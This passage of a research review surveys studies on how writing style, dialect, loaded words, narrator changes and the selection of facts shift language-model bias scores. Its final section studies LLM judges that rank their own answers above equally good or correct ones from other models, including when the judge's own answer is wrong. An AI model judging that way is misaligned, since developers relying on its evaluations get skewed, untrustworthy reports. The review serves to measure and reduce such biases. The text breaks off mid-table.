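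Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use style as a stand-in for gender. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a small Llama model, and it was most accurate at the same layer for both style and the gender of the name. This is weak evidence, since one layer holds information about many things. If the models were inferring gender and treating women differently, a woman's name should have had a similar effect, but it did not. The models are more likely reacting to the style itself. Women would still be affected more often, but masking names would not help them.

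### Formality, complexity and typing errors

The women's style combines several features, so the experiment can't show which of them matters. *Disentangling Writing-Style Bias in LLMs* varies three features of writing separately. It uses ten fictional applicants who ask for advice on graduate schools, each with fixed grades, test scores and experience. A model rewrote their requests at four levels of complexity, from simple to highly formal, and a second model checked that the facts and the question had stayed the same. The study also used four levels of typos and three levels of confused words, such as "effect" for "affect". Four recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, gave 17,275 answers.

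Typos and confused words in the requests made the answers shorter and warmer but had no detectable effect on how many schools the models recommended or how specific the advice was. Complexity affected both, as the most formal requests got about 1.3 fewer schools than the simplest, and another model rated the advice they received 0.43 points less specific on a five-point scale.

However, the result for schools depends on a correction for length. The most formal requests averaged about 162 words and the others about 115. Without the correction, formal requests got about 0.8 *more* schools. The correction assumes that ten extra words have the same effect whether they come from formal phrasing or from a longer list of achievements. Comparing formal and simple requests of equal length would avoid this problem.

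Formality also changes the results of standard bias tests. Zhao and colleagues found that measured bias dropped for informal text, and that scores for bias about appearance, sexual orientation and religion varied by more than 20% with changes in style. Larger models were somewhat more sensitive to style than smaller ones. A lower score on informal text doesn't necessarily mean that the model is fairer, because it may have understood the question less well.

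Formality matters when comparing input formats because extraction usually turns informal writing into tidy, complete sentences. If formal text raises the bias score, that increase could cancel out the decrease from removing loaded words.

### German dialects

Dialect points to a group more directly than hedging or formality does. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) uses 350 Wikipedia texts, 50 in each of seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German. GPT-4o translated the texts into standard German, and a native speaker checked and corrected every translation.

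Ten models read each dialect text and its translation as the work of two different writers. In one task, they assigned adjectives such as "scholarly" and "illiterate" to the writers. In the other, they wrote a short profile of each writer and then decided, for example, which one should apply to be a psychiatrist and which a farmworker. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference and 1 means every choice followed the stereotype of dialect speakers.

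On education, GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for adjectives and 0.91 for decisions, so it gave the dialect writer the less educated option more than 95% of the time. The other models were generally biased in the same direction, and the texts' topics made little difference. In every significant comparison of decisions based on the texts, the larger model in a family was more biased than the smaller one.

These scores measure how consistent a preference is, but not how strong. The models had to divide the adjectives and jobs between two writers, with almost no other information about them. A model that would rate the writers 70 and 69 out of 100 could still choose the same one every time and score 1. The experiment therefore can't show how much lower a model would rate a dialect speaker when it rates texts one at a time.

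Bui and colleagues also checked whether the models were treating dialect as faulty text. They altered about half the words in the standard German texts by changing letters or by inserting, deleting or replacing words. For every trait except friendliness, every model was more biased against the dialect texts than against the damaged ones, although some of the differences were not significant. Correcting the spelling would therefore not remove all of the bias.

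In another version, the models saw no sample texts, only labels such as "Writes in Alemannic German dialect". In the decision task, the labels and the texts produced significantly different scores in 52 of 60 comparisons, and the labels produced more bias in 88% of those. This is the opposite of Van Koevering and Field's result, in which they detected an effect from style but none from names.

An extractor could make dialect bias worse if it names the dialect it removes. For example, it might turn a Bavarian post into standard German but add the fact "The author writes in Bavarian", and that label may have a stronger effect than the dialect itself. Removing dialect from the text only helps if the list of facts doesn't mention it.

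### Loaded words in political claims

Loaded words are the main target of neutral rewording. In *PolBiX*, Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues (2025) tested how these words affect fact-checking. They collected German claims from news articles, social media and a set of fact-checked statements, and replaced one word in each with a milder or harsher term. One pair was "coal power plants" and "dirt slingers". Six models then classified each version as true or false.

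One annotator judged 31% of 3,677 pairs to be factually similar, and a second accepted about 80% of those, which left 930 pairs. Five annotators then labelled each replacement as judgemental or not, and as a political shift to the left, to the right or neither. They agreed poorly on political direction, scoring 0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Jakob and colleagues used a regression to separate the effect of judgement from that of political leaning. The table converts their results into probabilities. It takes a claim that a model would call true half the time, and gives the chance of "true" after each change:

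| Model | Judgemental word instead of a non-judgemental one | Right-leaning word instead of a left-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | 11% | 48% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 20% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 39% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29% | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 36% |

All the effects of judgemental words were significant, but the effects of political leaning were significant only for the two Llama models. Jakob and colleagues conclude that judgement matters more than leaning, though for Llama 4 Maverick the two effects were about the same size. o4-mini showed no significant effect of leaning on average, but it significantly favoured left-leaning words on social topics and leaned the other way on economic ones.

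Telling the models to evaluate the claims objectively did not remove the effect of judgemental words. For Llama 3.3, the 26% in the table fell to 19% with this instruction. Llama 4 Maverick failed to give a valid answer to 92% of these prompts, so the researchers excluded it from this part.

The models may sometimes have been right to change their answers, because a judgemental word can add a claim. The annotation rules counted "government" and "puppet government" as factually similar, although the second implies that someone else controls the government. A model could reasonably accept a claim that a government passed a law and reject a claim that a puppet government did. The word list also pairs "climate protection" with "eco-dictatorship". "Dirt slingers" is a fairer test, because it refers to the same power plants as the neutral term and mainly changes the attitude towards them.

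### Clinical notes after a neutral rewrite

If loaded wording causes a bias, rewriting the text in neutral language should remove it. Huang and colleagues tried this with their medical notes, which covered sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. The stigmatising versions contained up to 21 loaded phrases that expressed doubt about the patient, blamed the patient or described the patient's character in degrading terms. The models chose between treatments, which the researchers scored from 0 for the most dismissive option to 100 for the most comprehensive.

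More stigmatising phrases led to lower treatment scores. Phrases expressing doubt lowered the scores most, while those expressing blame most worsened the models' stated attitudes towards the patient, such as respect and empathy.

For each condition, Huang and colleagues then had the model with the largest bias rewrite the stigmatising note before choosing a treatment. The instructions defined the three kinds of language and told the model to keep every clinically relevant fact and add nothing. Rewriting helped less than letting the model reason for longer about the original note. Longer reasoning reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it, and it barely helped with the cirrhosis note that had the most stigmatising language. Neither method improved the models' attitudes much.

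Huang and colleagues conclude that the models are poor at recognising stigmatising language even though it influences them. But even a perfect rewrite might not have restored the original decisions, because the stigmatising notes also differ in content. The two notes on a patient with sickle cell disease include these differences, in paraphrase:

| Neutral note | Stigmatising note |
|---|---|
| He had difficulty getting to an appointment because he now has to wheel himself three blocks from the bus stop. | He did not turn up for his appointment. |
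| He could not get his last refill of a medicine. | He takes the medicine unreliably. |
| He seems distressed. | He has been swearing at a nurse. |

The stigmatising note mentions the three blocks, but not as the reason for the missed appointment. Since the instructions forbid additions, a rewrite could report the missed appointment politely but not explain it. A fairer test would have clinicians neutralise the stigmatising note under the same rules. If their version restored the treatment scores, the models' rewriting would be the problem. If it didn't, the remaining gap would probably come from the facts.

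### Changing the narrator

Extraction often changes who is telling the story, for example from "I questioned her decision" to "The author questioned his girlfriend's decision", and that alone may affect a verdict. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash make eleven kinds of edit to 2,939 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum. Four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then decided who was at fault. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited dilemmas and found that all kept the central conflict.

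| Edit | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Surface edits: delete a sentence, change a trivial detail or add an irrelevant one | 7.5% |
| New first-person version without the forum's jargon | 21.3% |
| Third-person version | 27.3% |
| Self-presentation: add a remark that favours or harms the narrator's case | 10.8% |

Only the changes of narrator are meant to leave all the facts intact. The surface edits alter facts, but only ones that should not affect the verdict. The self-presentation remarks differ in what they add. "I don't think I did anything wrong here" adds only the narrator's opinion, while "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" adds what others think. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is new evidence about the narrator's behaviour, so a model that changes its verdict after this remark may be reasoning well.

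The surface edits seem to have had a small effect, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat them as harmless because, on average, the models disagreed with themselves in 8.3% of dilemmas without any edit. That figure counts every dilemma in which three runs were not unanimous. A single rerun would differ from the majority verdict less often, probably in 3% to 5% of cases.

The effect of the narrator is much larger, but some of it may come from the instructions, which also differed between formats. In a separate test, the researchers kept the dilemmas the same but asked for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it, and 22.8% of verdicts changed. That test deliberately included more borderline cases, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but it shows that changing the instructions alone can change many verdicts. Isolating the narrator's effect would require keeping the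 instructions the same. A study of extracted facts could also compare a list written in the first person with one written in the third.

Narrators who defended themselves tended to receive more blame. In one dilemma, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine makes her anxious. Replacing his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" moved three of the four models from blaming nobody to blaming him. Across all the dilemmas, this remark raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points.

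### When the wording is evidence

Reacting to wording is sometimes right. "The new drug may reduce pain" is a weaker claim than "The new drug reduces pain", so a reader is right to trust it less, and deleting "may" would change the stated fact.

Experiments can make a reviewer's reaction to cautious wording look less reasonable than it is. Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared confident and cautious versions of the same papers, but a model had added the caution, so it was unrelated to the strength of the results. Outside the experiment, authors often hedge because their evidence is weak, and a reviewer who has learned this will mark down the cautious version. The lower mark is harder to defend if the reviewer can judge the results directly, because the hedging then adds little information.

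But a reaction that is right on average can still be unfair to a group. Suppose two groups of analysts each make 100 forecasts. Each group is sure about 50 and gets 90% of those right, and is unsure about the other 50 and gets half of those right. Group A hedges only when unsure. Group B also hedges on half the forecasts it is sure about, perhaps out of politeness.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
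| Forecasts without a hedge | 50, of which 90% are right | 25, of which 90% are right |
| Forecasts with a hedge | 50, of which 50% are right | 75, of which 63% are right |
| All forecasts | 70% right | 70% right |
| Average confidence of a reader who treats all hedges alike | 74% | 66% |

Across both groups, 58% of hedged forecasts are right, so the reader gives each one 58% confidence. This is correct on average, but it overrates Group A and underrates Group B, although the groups are equally accurate. Deleting every hedge would close the 8-point gap, but the reader could then no longer tell a forecast with a 90% chance of being right from one with a 50% chance. A better neutral version would state how sure the analyst is, if the analyst can supply this.

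Jakob and colleagues suggest that models may distrust emotional language because it is rarer in reliable texts. If so, a loaded word is some evidence about how reliable the source is, though it matters less to a fact-checker who can verify the claim. Loaded words in medical notes can also be informative, since a doctor who writes that a patient "insists" he is in pain has met the patient and may have a reason for doubt. But if doctors use the word more readily about some groups than others, a model that gives it the same weight for every patient will repeat their bias.

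Researchers can test whether wording carries useful information by using texts with known outcomes, such as forecasts that have since come true or failed. They would predict each outcome from the stated facts, then check within each group whether including the hedges or loaded words improves the prediction. If the wording adds nothing, reacting to it is an error. If it predicts outcomes differently across groups, a model that treats it the same for every group will be biased even though the wording is informative.

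## Bias that remains when only facts are left

After a researcher removes the names and loaded words from a text, the choice of facts can still favour one side. The most direct way to measure this effect would be to score the same material as full text, filtered text, extracted facts and neutralised facts. Searches of the research literature up to December 2026 found no study that did this, but several studies cover some of these formats.

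Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, compared verdicts based on full case descriptions with verdicts based on facts extracted from them. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, rewrote headlines in milder language but did not extract facts. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, gave models whole articles and traced which slanted facts reached the answers. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) filtered parliamentary motions to keep out persuasive language, giving models only the clauses that propose an action. It did not measure how much the removed preambles would have influenced the models.

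### How plain facts can slant a judgement

Two newspapers could cover the closure of the Mill Lane pool with the following lists. In this invented example, every statement is true.

| Newspaper A | Newspaper B |
|---|---|
| Engineers found in May that the pool's roof was unsafe. | Attendance at the pool rose last year. |
| Repairs to the pool would cost £2.3 million. | A petition to keep the pool open had 4,100 signatures. |
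| The pool lost £310,000 last year. | Greenfield Council closed the pool on Monday. |
| Greenfield Council closed the pool on Monday. | Repairs to the pool would cost £2.3 million. |
| The council will run free buses to the pool in Easton. | The council spent £2.6 million on new offices last year. |

List A makes the closure look unavoidable and list B makes it look like a bad decision, although both are neutrally worded. Most of the difference comes from omission, because B leaves out the unsafe roof and A leaves out the rising attendance and the petition. Some also comes from emphasis. The new offices have nothing to do with the pool, but mentioning them suggests that the council had money to spare. An extractor can add emphasis by accident if it splits one fact into several, for example by listing each fault in the roof separately.

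The order of facts can change how a reader interprets one that both newspapers report. Both lists give the repair cost in the same words. In A it follows the unsafe roof and reads as the price of fixing a serious problem, while in B it comes just before a larger sum for offices and looks affordable.

Such lists can produce a bias score even if the model has no preference between the parties. Suppose the model starts with a competence rating of 60 out of 100 and each fact changes it by a fixed amount, regardless of order. The roof adds 8 points, the loss 4 and the buses 3. Attendance subtracts 3, the petition 5 and the offices 8, and the other two facts have no effect. The council leader therefore scores 75 on list A, 44 on list B and 59 on a list of all eight facts. Suppose also that 60% of the articles about Harbour Party councils resemble B and the rest resemble A, with the proportions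 reversed for rival councils. Harbour Party leaders then average 56.4 and their rivals 62.6, so the bias score is 6.2 points. Neutral rewording can't reduce this score, because the facts contain no slanted wording to replace.

A rewriting tool may still make changes. *Neutralizing the Narrative* (2025), which describes a tool for rewriting news, acknowledges that a paragraph may seem biased because of the events it covers, regardless of the journalist's language, but the tool treats such paragraphs as biased language. It might therefore soften the finding about the roof, which would alter a fact without restoring any of the missing ones.

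Replacing individual words may change human readers' judgements very little. In Feroz and Kunst's first experiment, 179 Republicans rated ten opinion headlines, with their subheadings, from the liberal broadcaster MSNBC. Some were unchanged, and in others a model had replaced the emotive words but kept the story and facts. The replacements had no detectable effect on how trustworthy or complete the headlines seemed, or on readers' willingness to consider the view presented. In a second experiment, a model also changed how the headlines framed the issue, and conservatives then rated them higher on all three measures.

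Feroz and Kunst also had six OpenAI models answer as the participants would. The simulated conservatives reacted to the word replacements that real ones had ignored. So when a model rates a rewrite as fairer than the original, that is poor evidence that people will agree. However, playing a conservative reader is a different task from scoring a text, so the experiment doesn't show how the models' own ratings would change.

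### How much of the slant is in the facts

Fan and colleagues, who introduced the distinction between lexical and informational bias, also counted how often each occurs. Their dataset, BASIL, covers 100 news events from 2010 to 2019, each reported by Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post. Annotators read the three articles on an event together, without knowing which outlet had published each one. They marked every passage that might change a reader's feelings about one of the main people or groups. They labelled a passage as informational bias if it did this through tangential, speculative or background information.

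Fan and colleagues marked 1,727 passages as biased, of which 1,249 (72.3%) showed informational bias and 478 (27.7%) showed lexical bias. The informational share ranged from 69.5% to 73.6% across the three outlets. They suggest that journalists consciously try to avoid loaded words but can still introduce slant through the facts, on purpose or through carelessness. Lexical bias was concentrated in the first quarter of the articles, while informational bias was spread evenly, so cutting a dramatic opening would remove a much larger share of the lexical bias than of the informational bias. Nearly half of the informational bias (48.7%) was inside quotations.

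These figures suggest that perfect neutral rewording would leave most of the slanted passages in place. They don't show that facts cause 72% of a bias score, because one loaded word may influence a model more than several unflattering details. Extraction can also remove some informational bias. The Huffington Post wrote that Democrats wanted to see a report "before President Donald Trump has a chance to interfere", which presents a guess about the future as a fact. An extractor that excludes speculation would drop this clause but keep Fox's remark that the candidates were collecting email addresses.

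The count also depends on difficult judgements. The passages that two annotators marked separately had an overlap of only 0.34 for informational bias and 0.14 for lexical bias, where 1 would be a perfect match. Their passages matched the final, agreed version better (0.70 and 0.56), but they had written that version together. Their own politics sometimes affected their choices: a liberal annotator might mark a politician's support for an anti-abortion law as negative bias. They also disagreed about which details were relevant background, and settled this by checking the other two articles and treating a detail as probably relevant if another outlet had reported it. This rule is sensible, but it can't identify a fact that all three outlets left out.

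Models cannot yet reliably replace these annotators. Fettach and De Bie found that models marked too many passages for the three biases with the most obvious cues: a focus on bad news, deference to authority, and the belief that things are getting worse. When the models were given ten annotated articles as examples, only 9.2% of the passages they marked for these three biases matched a passage that people had marked for the same bias, and 60.8% were in text that no annotator had marked for any bias. For the other six biases, 26.9% matched. A model that labelled the pool facts this way might flag the £310,000 loss because it is negative and overlook the new offices.

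### Which slanted facts models pass on

Lai and colleagues extended the idea of informational bias from passages to single facts. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds documents and a model writes an answer from them, as in AI search. Their benchmark has 1,907 questions about American politics, each with a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on the same issue. Each article alone contains enough information for a complete answer, so differences between the answers should come from the choice of facts. The researchers built and used the benchmark in five steps:

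1. GPT-4o-mini answers the question three times, using a different article each time.
2. A model splits these answers into short facts, about 71,400 in total.
3. GPT-4o-mini checks whether another side reports the same fact. About 47,000 facts are shared in this way.
4. A detector compares each remaining fact with the other two accounts and decides whether including it could sway readers. It labels about 5,200 facts as slanted and 19,200 as neutral.
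5. The model being tested reads all three articles and answers the question, and the researchers count how many slanted facts from each side appear in its answer.

Lai and colleagues conclude that models amplify slanted facts from some sides more than others, but their evidence for this is weak. They left GPT-4o-mini out of the comparison because it had written the reference answers. The other four models repeated slanted facts from right-leaning articles more often than those from centrist ones, by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, but no individual model's gap was statistically significant. Some models repeated slanted facts from left-leaning articles more often than those from centrist ones, while others did so less often. Regenerating the answers to a sample of 100 questions changed the rates by up to 7 points, more than any of the gaps. Several newer models repeated slanted facts from centrist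 articles the most.

The evidence that slanted facts reach the answers at all is much stronger. On a subset of 500 questions, eight models repeated between 41% and 66% of the slanted facts, depending on the model and the side. Each model repeated a smaller share of the ordinary facts, between 35% and 54%. This difference does not prove that models prefer slanted facts, because the averages for slanted facts leave out questions that have none. The larger models in two families repeated more slanted facts than the smaller ones. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and the largest has 72 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to today's leading models.

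Training Llama-2-7B to prefer less slanted answers lowered the share of slanted facts in its answers from 7.9% to 2.6%, but the share of ordinary facts it covered also fell, from 45% to 23%. Lai and colleagues conclude that the slant fell mainly because the answers contained less information. These figures are hard to reconcile with their finding that the trained model repeated a larger share of the slanted facts from every side. If an answer contains more slanted facts and fewer facts overall, the slanted share should rise.

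The labels are also uncertain. Five people judged whether 594 facts were slanted, and their agreement was 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On 386 facts kept for testing, the detector's agreement with their combined verdict was 0.45. A typical annotator's agreement with the rest of the panel was about 0.35, so the detector does about as well as a person can. But people disagree so much about what counts as slanted that a gap of one to three points between political sides means little.

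#### The extractor's own selection

An extractor's choice of facts can depend on its instructions. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had two models summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court from the viewpoint of a judge, a prosecutor or a lawyer for one of the parties, or from no particular viewpoint. In a preliminary test, another model compared some of these summaries with neutral ones by legal experts and rated the bias in their omissions from 0 (none) to 10. The judge's summaries averaged about 6.5, the prosecutor's 0.1 higher and the defence lawyer's 0.5 higher.

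The prompt at least partly explains the defence lawyer's omissions, since it told the model to present arguments in the client's favour. Lack of space doesn't explain them, because those summaries averaged 670 words, while the judge's summaries of criminal cases averaged 380. The high score for the supposedly impartial judge is more surprising, and suggests that the scale mostly measured ordinary differences between two summaries of the same case.

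For their main analysis, Cho and colleagues used a more informative measure, which also works for lists of facts:

favourability = share of favourable facts included − share of unfavourable facts included

In the pool example, three facts are favourable to the council (the roof, the loss and the buses) and three are unfavourable (attendance, the petition and the offices). List A scores 1 − 0 = 1, list B scores 0 − 1 = −1, and the list of all eight facts scores 0. Comparing each party's average score before and after extraction would show whether the extractor had added a slant.

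A fact's position in the source can also affect whether it survives. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that 5.94% of model summaries gave too much weight to the beginning of the text, and 21.86% differed in tone from the original. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that the order of speakers in a debate affected how well the summaries represented them. The researchers could measure differences between parties only after they had dealt with this problem, and they then found that more of the content of left-of-centre speeches reached the summaries.

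### When one side supplies the facts

Even a perfect extractor can't correct a one-sided source. Jeong and Lee argue that criminal judgments are one-sided because their descriptions of the facts follow the prosecution's account and are written to justify a conviction. According to Cho and colleagues, the courts in the Swiss decisions record only facts that nobody disputes or that a party has proved, so even a plain list of those facts reflects the outcome of an argument.

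In Jeong and Lee's first experiment, the small model Qwen-2.5-7B decided whether defendants in Chinese criminal cases were guilty. It judged the case description directly with one prompt, and with another it used four extracted elements: the person who acted, the victim or target, the act and its consequences, and the person's state of mind. A model had rewritten real cases to create the innocent ones.

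| Prompt | Innocent defendants found guilty | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Case description | 29.6% | 70.4% |
| Extracted elements | 56.1% | 21.8% |

Extraction nearly doubled the rate of false convictions, which seems to indicate a worse bias, but it also made the model somewhat better at telling guilty defendants from innocent ones. With the case description alone, the model convicted 29.6% of both groups, so its verdicts were no better than chance. With the extracted elements, it convicted 56.1% of the innocent and 78.2% of the guilty, so it was much more likely to convict in either case.

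The form may have encouraged convictions. It uses the term "principal offender" for the person who acted, and it requires the extractor to infer that person's state of mind from the context. Inferred intent is a conclusion, which a faithful list of facts would not contain. The experiment is the closest available comparison of full text with extracted facts, but its result may not hold for a plainer list.

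#### Adding a defence lawyer

To counter the prosecution's account, Jeong and Lee have one model play both a judge and a defence lawyer. The judge decides in three steps: whether the act meets the definition of a crime, whether something such as self-defence justifies it, and whether the person can be held responsible. At each step, the lawyer looks for reasonable doubt and the judge reconsiders. The table compares this system with a simpler one that uses the extracted elements and the three steps but has no lawyer. The cases are 3,412 judgments from South Korean courts.

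| Model | Innocent defendants found guilty | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84.5% → 16.7% | 10.0% → 31.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.2% → 29.9% | 1.2% → 36.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.7% → 46.4% | 45.1% → 19.1% |

Arguing for the defence does not reliably reduce false convictions across models. They fell sharply for Qwen and Gemma, fell from 77% to 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, hardly changed for GPT-4.1 mini (59.7% to 58.5%), and rose for Llama.

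The two systems also differed in ways other than the lawyer. On another set of cases, Qwen convicted 56.4% of innocent defendants with the simpler system, 38.8% with the new system without its lawyer, and 23.2% with the lawyer. Adding the lawyer raised false acquittals from 2.0% to 21.6%. Jeong and Lee acknowledge that the lawyer moves the threshold for conviction and does not improve the model's reasoning. They consider this a good trade-off because a false conviction is harder to undo than a false acquittal.

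It is also unclear how many of the false convictions come from the way the facts were written. Acquittals are rare in the training data for such systems, and that alone could bias a model towards conviction. A clearer test would give the model the prosecution's and the defence's statements of fact from the same case, both reworded in neutral language. If the model convicted more often on the prosecution's version, the choice of facts would be the cause.

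The lawyer can't supply missing facts either, because it is given only the facts in the judgment. It can argue that they are consistent with self-defence, but it can't produce a witness whom the account left out. Police investigators rated its arguments in 50 cases as closely tied to the facts, with an average score of 4.86 out of 5.

### Testing the choice of facts

Changing which facts are included does not always change the result. *Judge AI* (2026) repeated an experiment, originally run on federal judges and law students, that varied how sympathetic the defendant was and how strongly precedent supported one side. Sympathy, which was legally irrelevant, influenced the human judges but not the models. However, the law specifies which facts should count, whereas a request to rate a council leader's competence does not, so the new offices could easily affect the score.

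Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, found that an automatic fact-checker was similarly stable. They had a model write passages supporting, refuting or weighing up each of 500 claims, and the system used these passages to search for evidence. Only about 42% of the documents found by either the supporting or the refuting search were found by both. Yet the mix of final verdicts shifted by at most 4%. The decisive evidence may have been among the shared documents, or individual verdicts may have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out.

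These results mean that rewording facts neutrally does not make the selection of facts neutral. The extracted and neutralised versions contain the same facts, so comparing them can't show whether the selection is slanted. To measure the selection's effect, the researcher has to change which facts are included and keep their wording fixed. In the pool example, giving the model all eight facts for every council, with their wording unchanged, would produce a rating of 59 for both parties and reduce the bias score from 6.2 to zero.

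Real events have no complete list of facts to use as a standard. *Media Bias Detector* makes the same point about news in general, where researchers without an agreed true account can only measure how outlets differ from one another. Combining the facts from several outlets would restore what one of them left out, such as the unsafe roof, but it would also add distractions, such as the offices. Researchers could score the combined list with and without the disputed facts and report both results.

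If the model writes about the leader instead of giving a number, its answer can also be slanted by what it omits. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), which tests whether AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them, rates each answer separately for tone and for whether it leaves out unfavourable information. With a single bias rating, an answer that described the pool closure in neutral words but never mentioned the petition could pass as balanced.

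## Models that favour their own answers, a case tested at several levels

Developers often use one language model to judge answers from several models, which may include the judge itself. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers above equally good or better ones from other models. It is a bias between authors, like those in earlier sections, but here the favoured author is the judge itself.

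Self-preference is useful for testing whether bias depends on input format because it has two plausible causes at different levels. A model judging answers might favour its own style, which a rewrite can remove, or it might favour answers that express its own opinion, which rewording leaves unchanged.

### Separating self-preference from quality

A judge that writes the best answers should often choose them. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known solutions and found that much of the self-preference of stronger models was justified because their answers were better. How often a judge picks its own answer is therefore a poor measure of bias.

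Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoid this problem by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight models answered 620 real questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question from best (1) to worst (8), without seeing who had written them. The measure for each answer is:

self-preference = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the judge that wrote it

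All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The published results imply these average ranks for three of them:

| Judge | Rank it gave its own answers | Rank the other judges gave them | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.74 | 4.68 | 2.94 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.04 | 2.01 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 5.89 | 6.62 | 0.73 |

Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answers first, but the other judges also put them near the top. An answer that others already rank second can gain only one place, so its score of 0.97 is close to the maximum. Its bias may therefore be stronger than the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests. Qwen3.5 122B rarely ranked its own answers first, but it placed them higher than the other judges did.

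Current models clearly favour their own answers even when the names are hidden. These rankings can't show why, because each answer contains both the model's style and its medical opinion.

### Changing the style of one answer

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to separate the two. Five models from 2024 and 2025 answered four-option multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words and gave a short reason for each answer. The same models then judged pairs of answers, with access to the passage. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. Mahbub and Feng dropped inconsistent verdicts and pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong.

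The paper calls self-preference harmful when the judge picks its own wrong answer over a correct one. The three larger models were more accurate judges overall but did much worse when their own answer was wrong and the other was correct. DeepSeek-V3 had the better answer in 66% of its comparisons with other models but chose its own in 73%.

In a separate conversation, the judges had to say which answer they had written. Judges that picked their own wrong answer also tended to identify it as theirs, with a correlation of 0.63. Mahbub and Feng take this as evidence that self-recognition partly causes self-preference. But the correlation could also arise if a judge can't recognise its writing and claims whichever answer it thinks is right. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), an earlier study found that models asked to identify their own text just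 chose the answer that seemed best.

#### Two synonyms

To make recognition harder, Mahbub and Feng had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. All five judges became less likely to pick their own wrong answers. Four additional judges show the size of the effect:

| Judge | Picked its own wrong answer | Recognised its own answers overall |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 73.2% → 66.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
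| Kimi-K2 | 71.2% → 67.8% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 71.7% → 68.6% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4% → 36.1% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

A drop of three to seven points is notable for a change of only two words, although most of the preference remained. The drop does not seem to come from the synonyms making the answers worse, because the same edits had much less effect when neither answer was the judge's own, and human raters saw no difference in quality across 500 examples.

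The table gives less support to self-recognition as the cause. Mistral almost never recognised its own answers, yet it picked its own wrong answers more often than any of the other three picked theirs. Its bias also fell the most, while its recognition hardly changed. A judge could favour familiar writing without identifying the author. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that five models were all less uncertain about the next word when reading their own text than when reading another model's, which is a possible mechanism for this preference.

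The edit also makes judges less likely to choose their own answers when those are right. Overall accuracy across harmful and harmless cases rose for six of the nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.

#### Paraphrasing the rival

If style causes the bias, removing the difference in style should reduce it further. Mahbub and Feng therefore had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. Contrary to their expectation, harmful self-preference rose above its original level. The judges also became better at identifying their own answers.

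Mahbub and Feng's explanation is that once style is removed, the judge relies on shared belief and chooses the answer it agrees with, which is usually its own. This explains why some bias remains, but it doesn't easily explain an increase. The judge already agreed with its own answer before the paraphrase, so if style also favoured that answer, removing the effect of style should have reduced the bias.

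The paraphrase may have weakened the rival's argument. In the harmful cases, the judge paraphrased a correct answer that it had rejected, and it could easily have lost a decisive detail. Mahbub and Feng's checks with human raters and uninvolved judges covered the synonyms but not these paraphrases. A third model could paraphrase both answers to avoid the problem.

#### Style against opinion

Mahbub and Feng also put the two causes, shared opinion and familiar style, in conflict. The judge wrote a reason for the rival's option, and the rival wrote one for the judge's option. The judge then had to choose between the rival's text, which supported the option the judge had picked, and its own text, which supported the option it had rejected.

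The three stronger judges moved towards the rival's correct option when they had written the reason for it themselves. The two weaker judges stuck more firmly to their own wrong option when a rival argued for it. Mahbub and Feng conclude that stronger models recognise their own writing and may prefer it even to their own opinion.

However, the quality of the arguments could produce both results. A strong judge usually writes a better reason than its rival, so the swap gives the correct option a better defence, while for a weak judge it gives the wrong option the better defence. A judge that follows the more convincing argument would therefore behave as Mahbub and Feng observed. Showing the same pairs to uninvolved judges would test this, because their choices should shift in the same direction if the arguments are responsible.

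#### Wrong answers from someone else

A judge that picks its own wrong answer may be biased towards itself, or it may have misunderstood the passage and would make the same mistake whoever had written the answer. To separate these explanations, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, then subtracted the judge's preference for that answer from its preference for its own.

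On the questions that Mahbub and Feng used, the results for three of the five judges were:

| Judge | Preference for its own wrong answer | Preference for another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
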